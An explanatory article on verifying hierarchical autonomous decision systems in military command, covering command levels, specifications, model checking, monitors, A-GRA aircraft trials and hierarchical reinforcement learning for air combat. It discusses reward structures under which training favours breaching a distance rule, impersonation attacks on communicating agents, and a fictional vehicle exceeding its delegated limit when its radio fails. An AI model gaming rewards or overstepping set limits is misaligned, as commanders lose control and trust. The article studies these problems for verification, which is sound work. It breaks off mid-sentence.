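# Verification of hierarchical autonomous decision systems in military command structures

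## What are the levels of military command, and what does it mean to verify one?

A hierarchical autonomous decision system is a set of computer programs that work as a chain of command. The program at the top makes a broad plan and sends out orders. Programs below it turn those orders into tasks for groups of vehicles, and a program on board each vehicle steers it. Reports travel back up the chain. Armed forces are introducing such programs for uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Before a commander relies on the programs, someone has to verify them, which means showing that they will do what they should and will not do what they must never do.

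The subject draws on military doctrine and software engineering. Each has a settled vocabulary, but a few words mean different things in the two.

### From strategy to steering

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022), which sets out the principles that the UK's armed forces teach and work by, distinguishes three levels of operations. At the strategic level, ministers and the most senior commanders set long-term objectives and decide what military force should contribute to them. At the operational level below it, a joint commander (one with authority over sea, land and air forces) plans major operations and combines them into campaigns. This commander can raise or lower a campaign's intensity by changing the number, type, place or limits of its tactical operations. The commander also often keeps control of equipment that several tactical commands need and allocates it as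 they need it. At the tactical level, a commander directs particular units in a particular engagement or task.

Planning follows much the same steps wherever it happens. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) lists four: analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, compare them by wargame or simulation, and choose one.

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that the boundaries between the levels blur in practice. A task force commander in the field works at both the operational and the tactical level, and political necessity sometimes leads the strategic level to direct a single tactical action, bypassing the operational level. The US Army introduced the operational level in its 1982 field manual to connect tactical actions with military strategic objectives. In *Levels of Failure*, a paper for the US Marine Corps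 staff college, LeFever (2020) argues that the three-level model no longer serves its purpose, partly because strategy now reaches well beyond military matters. This objection matters less for software than for a staff college, since a program mainly needs a definite source for its orders. The bypassing of the operational level matters more, because a designer cannot rely on doctrine to assume that tactical orders come only from that level.

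The tactical level is the lowest in military doctrine, because a helmsman or pilot handles the decisions below it. Without a crew, a program makes those decisions, which adds a fourth level, the vehicle level. This is the control of a single aircraft, boat or ground vehicle, including steering and collision avoidance.

*Autonomous Systems Architectures*, a textbook chapter, describes a control hierarchy as a tree. Each program takes commands from the one program above it, delegates work to those below, and packages their data to send upwards. Programs near the top make more abstract decisions. The lowest programs, which do the steering, usually work with continuous quantities, such as speed or rudder angle, whereas higher programs usually choose between separate alternatives. In the chapter's satellite example, the upper program works with the fact that a thruster is broken, while the controller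 below it works with a fuel pressure of 65.3. This difference affects which verification methods suit each level.

### Commander's intent

In British and American doctrine, orders deliberately leave the choice of means to the subordinate. Under this approach, called mission command, the superior explains the purpose of the operation in a statement known as the commander's intent. The US Army, in an older edition of its manual on the subject, describes mission command as the use of orders that enable "disciplined initiative" within that intent.

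A Small Wars Journal article on how to write such a statement lists three components: the broader purpose of the operation, the key tasks that the force as a whole must perform, and the end state, meaning the conditions that should hold afterwards. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* points out that tasks may change as the situation develops, while the purpose continues to guide the people carrying them out. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross a river. If the enemy starts to wade across a ford two kilometres upstream, the company commander knows to move there, even though the orders did not mention the ford.

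Orders become more detailed as they pass down the chain of command. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* quotes a rule under which the highest authority issues the shortest and most general orders, and each command below adds the precision it finds necessary.

This works among people because they share a background. The UK Ministry of Defence names common doctrine, mutual trust, obedience to orders and initiative as the foundations, and holds that trust grows only through shared experience, training and testing. It also expects a commander to give some subordinates more freedom than others. A program has no such background unless a designer supplies it. Between two programs, an order consists of a task, its limits and the conditions for reporting back, and the interface is the agreed form and meaning of the orders and reports they exchange. Any part of the commander's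 intent that the interface cannot express is lost. Large language models can take in a written statement of intent, and Park and colleagues see potential in them for drafting courses of action, but someone must then verify that the model has interpreted the statement correctly.

### Words that change meaning between trades

An engineer who comes to this subject from self-driving cars is likely to misread "operational", because military forces place the operational level between the strategic and the tactical. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard reference in vehicle engineering, places it at the bottom. Its strategic functions are choosing destinations and waypoints, its tactical functions include planning a manoeuvre, and its operational functions include steering, accelerating and braking. In a chain of command,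 these operational functions belong to the vehicle level.

The word "level" is also ambiguous. SAE International's Levels 0 to 5, which its September 2026 edition retains, grade how much of the driving a machine takes over from a person and are unrelated to levels of command. In military usage, an "operational domain" is a sphere of activity such as sea, land or air, and the term has no connection with the operational level.

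*AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) uses "tactical autonomy" for units or teams that act independently within one mission, which fits the military sense of "tactical". It uses "strategic autonomy" for the freedom of a nation or organisation to choose its own broad security goals, which is a political condition that engineers cannot build into a system.

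### Six boats and a specification

For example, a navy might watch a stretch of sea with six uncrewed boats in two groups of three. At the operational level, a planner divides the area between the groups. A real operational headquarters deals with far more than six boats, but the planner belongs at this level because it divides forces and areas. At the tactical level, each group has a controller that gives every boat one of four tasks: patrol, follow, block or return. At the vehicle level, each boat has its own steering program.

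A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must never do. The navy's has two requirements:

- No boat comes within 200 m of a neutral vessel.
- A boat follows every contact within ten minutes. (A contact is a vessel that one of the boats has detected.)

Both rules must be made more precise before anyone can check them. The first becomes a requirement that each of the six boats stay at least 200 m from every neutral vessel at every moment of the mission. The second needs definitions of when the ten minutes start and what "follow" means. If any boat first detects a contact at time T, then by T + 10 minutes some boat must have the follow task for that contact and have it within sensor range. Being too close for even an instant breaks the distance rule, whereas nobody can declare the ten-minute rule broken until the ten minutes have run out.

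| Level | What it decides | What it is answerable for |
|---|---|---|
| Operational: the planner | Which group takes which part of the sea | Areas in which a boat can reach any contact in time |
| Tactical: the group controller | Which boat has which task | Giving a boat the follow task promptly, and giving no task that a boat can perform only inside 200 m |
| Vehicle: the steering program | Course and speed | Keeping 200 m from neutral vessels, and reaching the contact without delay |

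The distance rule depends mainly on the steering program, since only that program can turn the boat. The ten-minute rule depends mainly on the group controller, but also on the planner. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 9.3 km in ten minutes, so if the planner gives a group an area 40 km across and all three boats are at one end, the group controller cannot get a boat to the other end in time, whatever tasks it assigns. Both rules apply at once whenever a contact turns out to be neutral, because the boat must then follow it from more than 200 m away.

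People remain in charge at the strategic level. They decide whether to watch this stretch of sea, and they are accountable for the choice of 200 m and ten minutes.

### The vocabulary of checking and learning

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, by proof or by measured testing. For the steering program, it means showing that the boat keeps 200 m away from every neutral vessel.

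Validation means showing that the specification is what the users need. Suppose a trawler drags a net 300 m behind it. A boat can pass 250 m astern of the trawler, satisfy the distance rule and still run into the net. Verification would not catch this mistake, because it is in the specification. The ten-minute rule has a similar weakness. If four contacts appear in one group's area at about the same time, too far apart for one boat to follow two, three boats cannot follow them all. The navy then has to decide whether it wants more boats or a rule about which contact comes first.

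Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, and comparing what happens with the specification. The navy might send a boat through a bay with anchored dummy vessels and log how close it comes to them on each pass.

Model checking automatically searches every state that a model can reach for a violation of the specification. For example, if a group controller has three boats with four possible tasks each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of tasks. If there are at most two contacts at a time, and each is absent, followed, or waiting for some whole number of minutes from 0 to 10, then each contact has 13 possible conditions and the model has 64 × 13 × 13 = 10,816 possible states. The model checker visits every state that the controller's rules can lead to, and looks for one in which a contact has waited its full ten minutes and the clock advances with no boat following it. If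 it finds one, it prints the sequence of events that led there, so the engineer can see what to repair.

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Today it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. A steering policy might take in the positions and speeds of nearby vessels and output a rudder angle and an engine setting. No programmer writes the network's rules, and *Autonomous Systems Architectures* lists neural networks among the components that are difficult to analyse formally and whose behaviour is often hard to explain.

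Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The navy's engineers could give a simulated boat 1 point for every minute it keeps a contact in range and deduct 100 points each time it comes within 200 m of a neutral vessel. Over many simulated voyages, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that the total tends to rise. The specification forbids coming that close to a neutral vessel, but a boat that does so once and thereby gains 101 minutes in range of its contact still ends up one point ahead, so training can favour the breach. A high score therefore doesn't show that the policy meets the distance rule, and the engineers have to verify that separately.

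### Proof, trial and watch-keeping

People say that a system "has passed verification" on the strength of very different evidence.

A proof about a model covers every state of the model, including combinations that no trial would reach, but it gives no assurance about anything the model leaves out. The 10,816-state model, for example, counts a contact as followed as soon as a boat has the follow task. The model does not include propellers, so the proof still holds when a boat has the task but cannot move because a rope is caught around its propeller.

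Trials test the real boat, but only in a sample of the situations it might meet, so they give a statistical estimate. Suppose a boat completes 300 trial voyages and never breaks the distance rule. If the chance of a breach on any voyage were p, the chance of 300 clean voyages would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The navy can claim, with 95% confidence, that the boat breaks the rule on fewer than about one voyage in a hundred. To claim fewer than one in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 300,000 clean voyages. The estimate also holds only for voyages like those in the trial, with similar traffic and weather, and an enemy has good reason to create conditions that the trial did not include.

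The remaining kind of evidence comes from the mission itself. A run-time monitor is a program that checks a running system against a specification, for example by measuring the distance to every neutral vessel once a second. It doesn't need to know how the policy steering the boat works, so it can check a neural network as well as it can check hand-written code. However, it covers only the voyage in progress and depends on the boat's sensors. If the radar misses a small wooden fishing boat, the monitor misses it too. The monitor must also raise the alarm early enough for the boat to respond. At 30 knots, an alarm at 400 m from a stationary vessel leaves about 13 seconds to turn before the boat reaches the 200 m limit. For the ten-minute rule, a monitor can warn in the eighth minute that no boat is following a contact, but the warning is of little use if all three boats in the group are already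 busy.

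## How do current military systems divide decisions between levels?

The six-boat patrol has a program at every level from the planner down to the steering, but few real systems automate that many levels. The military aircraft in current trials have software at the vehicle level and in part of the tactical level, and people do the planning above that. Less is public about software for the operational level because, as Park and colleagues point out, armed forces disclose few details of their planning systems. Park and colleagues do cite reports that the US military's Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform, uses Anthropic's language model Claude to analyse intelligence and help rank potential targets.

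### Two early designs

*The Rational Behavior Model* (Byrnes, 1993), a doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides the software of an uncrewed submarine into strategic, tactical and execution levels. The strategic level sets out the mission in if-then rules, which a mission specialist can change without reprogramming the levels below. The tactical level consists of software objects, each with its own data and behaviours, and several are named after members of a ship's crew, such as the navigator, the engineer and the weapons officer. The execution level is conventional step-by-step code that runs the control loops that keep the submarine stable. All three levels control a single submarine, so they all belong to the vehicle level of a military chain of command, despite the names "strategic" and "tactical".

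The interface between the top two levels is deliberately narrow. The strategic level can send a command or a yes-or-no question, and the tactical level can only acknowledge the command or answer true or false. The strategic level stores no positions or speeds. This keeps the mission rules easy to read, and Byrnes compares working through them to an exercise in propositional calculus, the logic of statements that are either true or false. The disadvantage is that the tactical level cannot interrupt, so the strategic level can detect a change only by querying the tactical level about it.

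The execution level therefore handles emergencies. If the submarine is about to hit something, this level overrides orders from above until conditions return to normal, so the mission rules have to allow for orders that the submarine did not carry out. Byrnes also recommends a last-resort action for each phase of a mission, such as surfacing or stopping.

Byrnes tested the design in computer simulations of the school's submarine on a search-and-rescue mission, using two versions of the rules. One version worked backwards from the final goal to the steps it required, and the other worked forwards from the current phase of the mission. He reported that the design made the software more concise, more reliable and easier to modify. Simulations are reasonable evidence that the software was more concise and easier to modify, but weaker evidence that it would be more reliable at sea.

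A later design, 4D/RCS, covers far more of the chain of command. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS*, developed it for the US Army's uncrewed vehicles at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. It is a tree of nodes, and every node has the same four parts:

- Sensory processing turns sensor signals into objects and events.
- The world model holds the node's picture of its surroundings and predicts the results of possible plans.
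- Value judgement scores those results for cost, risk and benefit.
- Behaviour generation chooses a plan and sends orders to the nodes below.

The nodes differ mainly in how far ahead they plan.

| 4D/RCS level | What it coordinates | Plans ahead | Replans every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 hours | 25 minutes |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
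| Section | Several vehicles | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Vehicle | All the subsystems of one vehicle | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| Subsystem | One function, such as driving around obstacles | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Primitive | Groups of actuators, such as steering and brakes | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Servo | Individual actuators | 0.05 seconds | 0.005 seconds |

These timings are illustrative, and the battalion is notional. The design for Demo III, an Army programme with experimental ground vehicles, had only the five levels from section to servo. A battalion belongs to the tactical level in military usage, so no node in the table plans a campaign.

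Each level from the section down to the primitive level also has a map whose range and resolution suit its plans. The section's map reaches 2 km with a resolution of about 30 m, while the subsystem's reaches 50 m at 40 cm. A ditch two metres wide could therefore stop the vehicle but may not appear on the section's map.

Orders and status reports pass only between a node and the nodes directly above and below it, although any two nodes may share other information. The command tree can change during a mission. A base controller might direct a group of uncrewed aircraft during take-off, then hand them to a route controller and later to a combat controller. Verification therefore has to cover the handovers as well as the orders of every controller that might take charge.

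### How an order becomes more detailed

In 4D/RCS, each node accepts a fixed vocabulary of commands. Albus and colleagues list the vocabularies for Demo III, and with them a reconnaissance order could pass down the tree like this:

1. The section receives the command PerformRouteReconnaissance for a particular route. The order can also set the speed, the formation and the acceptable risk.
2. The section's node sends one vehicle the command ReconnoiterRoute, with a start point, an end point and a deadline.
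3. The vehicle's node sends its driving subsystem the command GoWithinCorridorTo. This gives a position, speed and heading, together with the left and right boundaries of the corridor.
4. The driving subsystem plans a path around the obstacles and sends a series of GoTo commands, typically half a second apart.
5. The two lowest levels convert these into speeds and accelerations, and then into positions or forces for individual actuators.

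Human headquarters also add precision to an order at each step, but the content of a 4D/RCS command is different. It has six standard elements: the action, the goal and its deadline, then the same three for the next action. The purpose of the order is not included. If a landslide blocks the route, the vehicle can look for a bypass, but it cannot determine whether the bypass is useful because the command does not specify whether the route is for tanks or for soldiers on foot.

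### Mission software and flight software

The US armed forces now carefully separate an uncrewed aircraft from the software that decides what it should do. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, defines the interface between the two. According to the Department of the Air Force's briefing slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft manufacturer provides "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions. Another company can provide "mission autonomy", which performs tactical and mission-level functions.

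Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that a consortium that includes the Air Force developed the standard and a software kit for the mission suppliers. The aircraft manufacturers then integrate the two kinds of software.

Much of the reason is commercial. The Air Force wants to buy mission software separately from aircraft, and to replace either without depending on a single company. According to the Department of War's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* portal, the aim is to move mission software between aircraft in hours rather than months.

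The boundary also matters for safety. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that the Air Force made the technical standards public in July 2026, and that separating mission software from flight software lets the service update the mission software without affecting airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely). According to the 2025 slides, A-GRA minimises the effects on airworthiness, a weaker claim that is easier to defend. An update leaves airworthiness unaffected only if the flight software can safely handle every order the new mission software might send.

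Even then, some requirements must be verified again when one level is replaced, despite the separation. If the navy in the six-boat example buys a new group controller, it must verify the ten-minute rule from the beginning, but it does not have to verify the distance rule again, provided that the old steering program satisfies that rule whatever task it receives.

### Flights with real aircraft

The Air Force is using the A-GRA standard for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed "wingmen" that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In February 2026, the service announced that the standard worked on two prototypes with mission software from two suppliers (Defense One, *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*, 2026). General Atomics' YFQ-42 flew with software from RTX Collins, and Anduril's YFQ-44 with software from Shield AI. The Air Force Life Cycle Management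 Center's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes these tests as semi-autonomous. General Atomics says that in one flight, an operator on the ground sent commands to a YFQ-42A, which carried them out for more than four hours.

Smith also reports that a YFQ-44A later switched from Shield AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's own Lattice during a single flight. The Collins and Shield AI programs have now each flown on both prototypes.

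The Air Force calls the February result a validation of the architecture. In verification terms, it was a test of the interface, and it showed that programs from different companies could exchange orders and data with different aircraft. This is useful evidence because the main purpose of a common interface is to work with more than one supplier. The test provides little evidence of how often either program makes the right tactical decision.

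The wingmen have had little practice with the rest of the force. In *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, Trevithick (2026) reported on 15 September that they were due to join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, where the Air Force can test how they work with crewed aircraft and other forces. According to the Department of War portal, five companies are competing to supply the mission software, and the Air Force will choose the aircraft and the software separately. It planned to decide on production of the first batch during 2026.

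The Navy has gone a step further up the chain of command, with part of the chain simulated. On 11 December 2025, it flew two BQM-177As, jet drones that normally serve as targets, at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. According to Southern Maryland News Net, a virtual F/A-18 fighter led the two real drones, which flew under Hivemind, against two virtual enemy aircraft. The fighter ordered the drones to defend set patrol positions, and they responded when the enemy aircraft tried to enter the area. The trial also used the Navy's version of the A-GRA interfaces. A Navy official said it was the first time her team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote-control operator's sight.

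This arrangement tests the orders between the leader and the drones without risking a crewed aircraft. However, a simulated enemy reflects no radar signal, so the trial could not show whether a drone's sensors would have found a real enemy.

The Navy had tested the lower level in an earlier flight, which checked the control laws that fly a BQM-177A and some basic autonomous behaviours. Southern Maryland News Net dates the flight to August 2025, but Ceder (2026), in Military Times, dates it to September.

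Ceder also reports on a trial during the Gray Flag exercise at Point Mugu in September 2026. Navy staff wrote a plan that set out what an aircraft should do and when. An MQ-20 Avenger, a large drone standing in for a future combat aircraft, then received the plan and carried it out. People still wrote the plan, but the link between the planning system and the aircraft was new. Such a plan is closer to a timetable than to a statement of intent, which makes it easier to verify but leaves less room for initiative.

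In combat, units can lose contact with their superiors or come under new ones. According to its *HIEROPHANT* page, Charles River Analytics is prototyping a tool for this problem under a US Office of Naval Research contract. The tool is meant to let uncrewed systems fit into existing command hierarchies and adapt when the hierarchy changes or communications are poor.

### Designs for the operational level

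Two designs from 2026 show what software might do further up the chain. Neither comes with results from a working system.

The first is the course-of-action generator that Park and colleagues propose. A language model extracts the commander's intent and the stated and implied tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Other models combine maps, weather and reports of the enemy into a picture of the situation. A generative model uses the terrain and the enemy's doctrine to estimate the positions of unobserved enemy units. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. The system then wargames several friendly plans against the enemy's most likely plan and ranks them by measures such as probability of success and expected damage. The commander sees the reasons for the ranking before choosing a plan.

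Park and colleagues argue that the operational and tactical levels need different wargames. At the operational level there are too many units to model individually, so the wargame puts them on a grid of squares or hexagons and gives each a single combat power score. The tactical wargame is more detailed. For a corps or division, it represents battalions and companies, and for a battalion or company it can represent individual weapons.

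Using a simpler model at the top is sensible, but it limits what the ranking can show. If an operational wargame represented three patrol boats as one symbol with one score, it could not reveal that all three were at the wrong end of their area, so the plan might rank first and still break the ten-minute rule. Errors can also enter earlier, during mission analysis. Park and colleagues say this stage needs the highest precision of any, because mistakes there are likely to produce flawed plans.

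The second design comes from researchers at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents, which are programs that can look up data and use other software over several steps. A coordinating agent divides each request from a commander or staff officer among specialised agents. The agents' permissions to see information and take actions depend on how the armed forces are using them.

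| Use | Data available to the agents | What they may produce | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, finance and maintenance data | Reports and analyses | No automated action directly affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data | Analyses and scenarios | Generals and the Ministry of Defence make every decision |
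| Operational | Command data for the whole theatre | Proposed courses of action | The operational commander must approve them |
| Tactical | Sensor data from one platform or unit, possibly in real time | Immediate alerts and suggestions | People directly control any action that affects weapons |

The agents in Braga and colleagues' system give advice and never order an attack. A person's approval is a useful safeguard only if that person can recognise a bad proposal, so Braga and colleagues require every recommendation to include the data behind it. By contrast, mission software under A-GRA directs what the aircraft does.

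Braga and colleagues also require each instruction to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command. This is sensible because an agent that accepts a forged order could serve the enemy while following every other rule. They cite tests in which attacks on groups of communicating agents, including impersonation, succeeded up to 100% of the time when the groups lacked adequate safeguards. Their own design is still conceptual. They propose testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise to measure the time it saves, the quality of its recommendations, its resistance to attack and how often people override it.

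### An order with limits

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of an order in which a commander delegates a task to a machine but reserves some decisions. None of these systems shows what such an order looks like. The paper argues that a commander should set a machine's purpose and limits instead of supervising its every action. The story and vehicle in the example are fictional.

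A soldier is badly wounded, and a threat from anti-aircraft missiles rules out evacuation by air. The commander decides to send him to a field hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one with moderate cover and a moderate risk of detection. The order has four parts:

- **Task:** take the soldier to surgical care by the chosen route.
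- **Priority:** put concealment ahead of speed.
- **First condition for reporting back:** report immediately if the risk of detection rises above the normal limit.
- **Second condition for reporting back:** if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the total journey time, notify the commander and recommend what to do.

The vehicle repeats the main points to confirm them and sets off. The track is dusty, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, and the vehicle informs the commander without waiting for permission. Then it comes to a fallen tree. The detour would add 7%, so the software messages the commander, but the message does not get through. The vehicle starts the detour anyway. When it is partway round, the commander receives the news and approves.

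Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. The commander in the story accepts that the vehicle exceeded its limit, but judges that it did so to achieve the purpose of the mission. That may well be the right decision for the wounded soldier, but it is a poor basis for verification because an engineer has to know before the mission whether the detour is allowed.

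The 5% limit is easy to check. On a 60-minute journey it allows three extra minutes, and the detour takes just over four. But the order does not specify whether the vehicle must wait for a reply after notifying the commander, how long it should wait if the radio fails, or whether the limit applies to each delay or to their total. A slowdown of 3% followed by a detour of 4% would exceed the limit only if the delays are added together.

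The commander could fill the gap with a fixed rule, but both of the obvious rules have problems. If the vehicle must always wait for a reply, the soldier might die beside a fallen tree where there is no radio signal. If it may always proceed without a reply, the limit no longer applies whenever communications fail, and an enemy can cause that by jamming the radio.

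## How do learned policies at different levels work together?

In 4D/RCS, engineers wrote out the commands that each node accepts and the rules for using them. Hierarchical reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rules with a trained policy at each level. The upper policy acts only by switching lower policies on. Designers still decide what the lower policies are for, so the upper policy can give only a few different orders, often just three or four.

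### Options and the slower clock

An option is a lower-level policy that an upper-level policy can switch on for a limited time. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a triple (*I*, *π*, *β*):

- *I* is the start set, which contains the states in which the upper level may switch the option on.
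- *π* is the policy that chooses the actions while the option is on.
- *β* is the stop condition. For each state, it gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the option ends there.

In the six-boat example, "follow" could be an option. Its start set might contain every state in which a contact is less than 9 km from the boat. Its policy would set the rudder and the engine. The stop condition might be 1 if the contact has left the area or a minute has passed, and 0 otherwise.

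The two levels then make decisions at different rates. If the steering policy acts twice a second and the group controller chooses once a minute, each choice covers 120 steering actions. Over the ten minutes that the navy allows for following a contact, the controller makes 10 choices for a boat and the steering policy takes 1,200 actions. This is the main attraction of the method, because a training algorithm has to work out which decisions led to a reward, and that is much easier with 10 decisions than with 1,200.

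The upper level receives the total reward accumulated while an option runs. Under the navy reward described earlier, the controller records 1 point for a one-minute order to follow a contact that stays in range, or −99 if the boat also breaks the distance rule once. The controller gets no information about which rudder turn caused the loss.

### Lower levels first

Engineers usually train the lower-level policies first, freeze their weights, and then train the upper level. If both levels learned at once, the same order from the upper level would have different effects as the lower policies changed, and the upper policy would be learning from outdated results.

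*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reviews several ways around this problem. In one, by Levy and colleagues, the levels learn together. If the upper level orders the lower level to reach state A and the lower level reaches state B instead, the algorithm records the attempt as if the order had been to reach B. The upper level can then learn which sequence of orders works, assuming the lower level will eventually carry them out properly.

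Freezing a policy is simpler and suits verification, because engineers can test exactly the policy that will go into service. But a frozen policy cannot adapt. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed lower-level policies may cope less well with new or fast-changing situations.

Designers also have to decide how much of the overall purpose to give the lower levels. Black describes an early design by Dayan and Hinton, in which managers at several levels guide an agent through a maze. The design conceals the overall reward from the lower levels, so they learn only to carry out instructions. This is almost the opposite of mission command. Concealing the reward keeps each manager's problem small, and the system learned much faster than a single-level one. However, at one point in the maze the lowest level learned to go north when it should have gone south, because of how the designers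 had divided the maze into squares. A later design by Vezhnevets and colleagues rewards the lower level both for following instructions and for the overall result.

### Three policies in one cockpit

The best-known early example is Lockheed Martin's program, which flew a single simulated F-16 fighter in the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials, a close-range air combat contest between programs held by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It came second and also beat an Air Force F-16 weapons instructor.

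According to Black, the program had three lower-level policies. One tried to stay in a pursuit position behind the opponent. Another took shots even when they were unlikely to hit, including from the side and head-on. The third was more cautious and tried to keep an attacking position even if it scored fewer hits. Lockheed Martin's engineers trained each one separately, with its own reward and range of starting positions, and then froze it. An upper-level policy chose among them ten times a second, while the chosen policy moved the controls fifty times a second.

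The combination did at least as well as the best of the three policies against any one opponent, and significantly better than any of them alone against several. In one fight, the aircraft closed too fast and overshot its opponent. The upper level then switched back to the cautious policy, and the aircraft regained its position and won.

Like Byrnes's submarine software, this program belongs entirely to the vehicle level. A system reaches the tactical level when its upper policy directs a team.

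### Teams of fighters with a learned commander

Selmonaj and colleagues, one of whom works for the Swiss defence procurement agency, Armasuisse, took that step in October 2025. Their simulated teams fly F-16s and slower A-4 Skyhawks. The simulator models flight physics in detail, but the only weapon is a cannon. An aircraft inside an opponent's firing zone, which is 3.5 km long and 8 degrees wide, has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step.

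Each type of aircraft has three lower-level policies, and each policy has its own reward:

- Engage earns a small reward for getting behind the nearest enemy and pointing at it.
- Attack earns between 1 and 10 points for destroying an enemy, with the most for a shot from directly behind.
- Defend earns a reward for increasing its distance from the enemy.

All three lose 5 points if the aircraft crashes, leaves the map or is shot down, and 0.1 points for every shot. They control the aircraft's roll, pitch, yaw, throttle and cannon, and receive data only on their own aircraft and the nearest enemy.

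Training went through these stages:

1. The policies learned in fights of one against one, at first against an aircraft that flew to random places.
2. The opponent then flew towards the learning aircraft and fired at it.
3. Each policy fought a copy of itself.
4. In "league play", each policy fought a random mixture of the policies from the third stage.
5. The researchers froze the lower-level policies and trained the commander policies in fights of three against three.

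The fourth stage clearly improved the attack policies. In single combat, the F-16's policy won 64% of fights against its third-stage version and lost 15%, while the A-4's won 56% and lost 19%.

Each type of aircraft has one commander policy. A separate copy runs for each aircraft of that type and decides only whether that aircraft should engage, attack or defend. It receives data on that aircraft, the two nearest enemies and the nearest friendly aircraft. The name "commander" is slightly misleading, because in a fight of three against three, three copies choose separately and none receives data on all six aircraft. Nothing in this arrangement prevents all three aircraft from attacking the same enemy.

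Each of the commander's choices lasts for at most 15 steps of the lower-level policy, and ends sooner if an aircraft is lost. If each of those steps takes one simulation step of 0.01 seconds, the commander chooses again at least every 0.15 seconds. It therefore acts less often than the lower-level policy, but far more often than any human commander could give orders.

Selmonaj and colleagues tested the result in 1,000 simulated fights for each team size and compared it with a single network that learned everything at once. A team wins by destroying every opponent.

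| Fight | Commander and lower-level policies: won / drew / lost | Single-level network: won / drew / lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% / 3% / 7% | 0% / 2% / 98% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% / 4% / 9% | 0% / 5% / 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% / 6% / 11% | 0% / 6% / 94% |

The commander had trained only with teams of three, so the results for larger teams are encouraging. The full system performed much better than the single-level network, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from having two levels. The single-level network also lacked the staged training and league play, and it faced strong opponents from the beginning. The researchers deliberately did not test each component separately.

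The opponents used the same trained policies but had no commander. They used attack 70% of the time, engage 20% and defend 10%. Since both sides had the same skills, the win rate mainly measures the advantage of choosing policies well over mixing them in fixed proportions. The simulation did not include missiles, and the win rate could be very different against an enemy with other tactics or longer-range weapons.

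A win rate does not guarantee safety either. A team that loses two of its three aircraft still wins if it destroys all three opponents. The same event also earns different rewards at the two levels. The attack policy receives 10 points for a perfect kill, twice the penalty for losing its own aircraft. The commander receives 5 for the same kill, so trading one aircraft for another at best breaks even. A specification would have to state which trades are acceptable.

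### What an earlier version shows

In May 2025, the same research group published a simpler version in which all aircraft fly at one altitude. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) used only two lower-level policies for each type of aircraft, fight and escape. The fight policy trained in five stages, starting against stationary targets. The commander could order an aircraft to escape or to fight either of the two nearest enemies.

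The best version won 63.7% of fights of three against three, lost 16.2% and drew 20.1%. Unlike the October paper, this one reports what happens when a single feature of the commander changes:

| Version of the commander | Fights won |
|---|---|
| Best version | 63.7% |
| Without the extra reward for good tactical choices | 55.9% |
| Cannot choose which enemy to fight | 53.5% |
| Receives data on three enemies instead of two, and can choose any of them | 48.2% |

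Surprisingly, the commander in the last row did worse despite having more information and more choice. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that looking at only two enemies makes the task simpler. The lesson for verifiers is that changing the interface can alter performance by 15 percentage points even when the lower-level policies stay the same.

The team with the commander won more than half of its fights with two to five a side, but most fights with ten or fifteen a side ended in draws. In fights of three against three, the commander's team won nearly 50% of the time against opponents that always fought and never tried to escape, a lower rate than against its usual opponents.

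The researchers also tried changing the penalty for friendly fire. The original reward penalized only the aircraft that fired, and they added a penalty for the aircraft that was hit. This reduced friendly fire but led to more draws. They kept the original reward because accepting some risk of friendly fire gave better results in combat. That is reasonable for exploring tactics in a simulator, but for a real system, people should set the acceptable risk in the specification before training begins.

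### Three levels on a wargame board

Black built a deeper hierarchy for a wargame played on a board of hexagons. It has levels called commander, manager and operator, and the orders between them are areas of the board:

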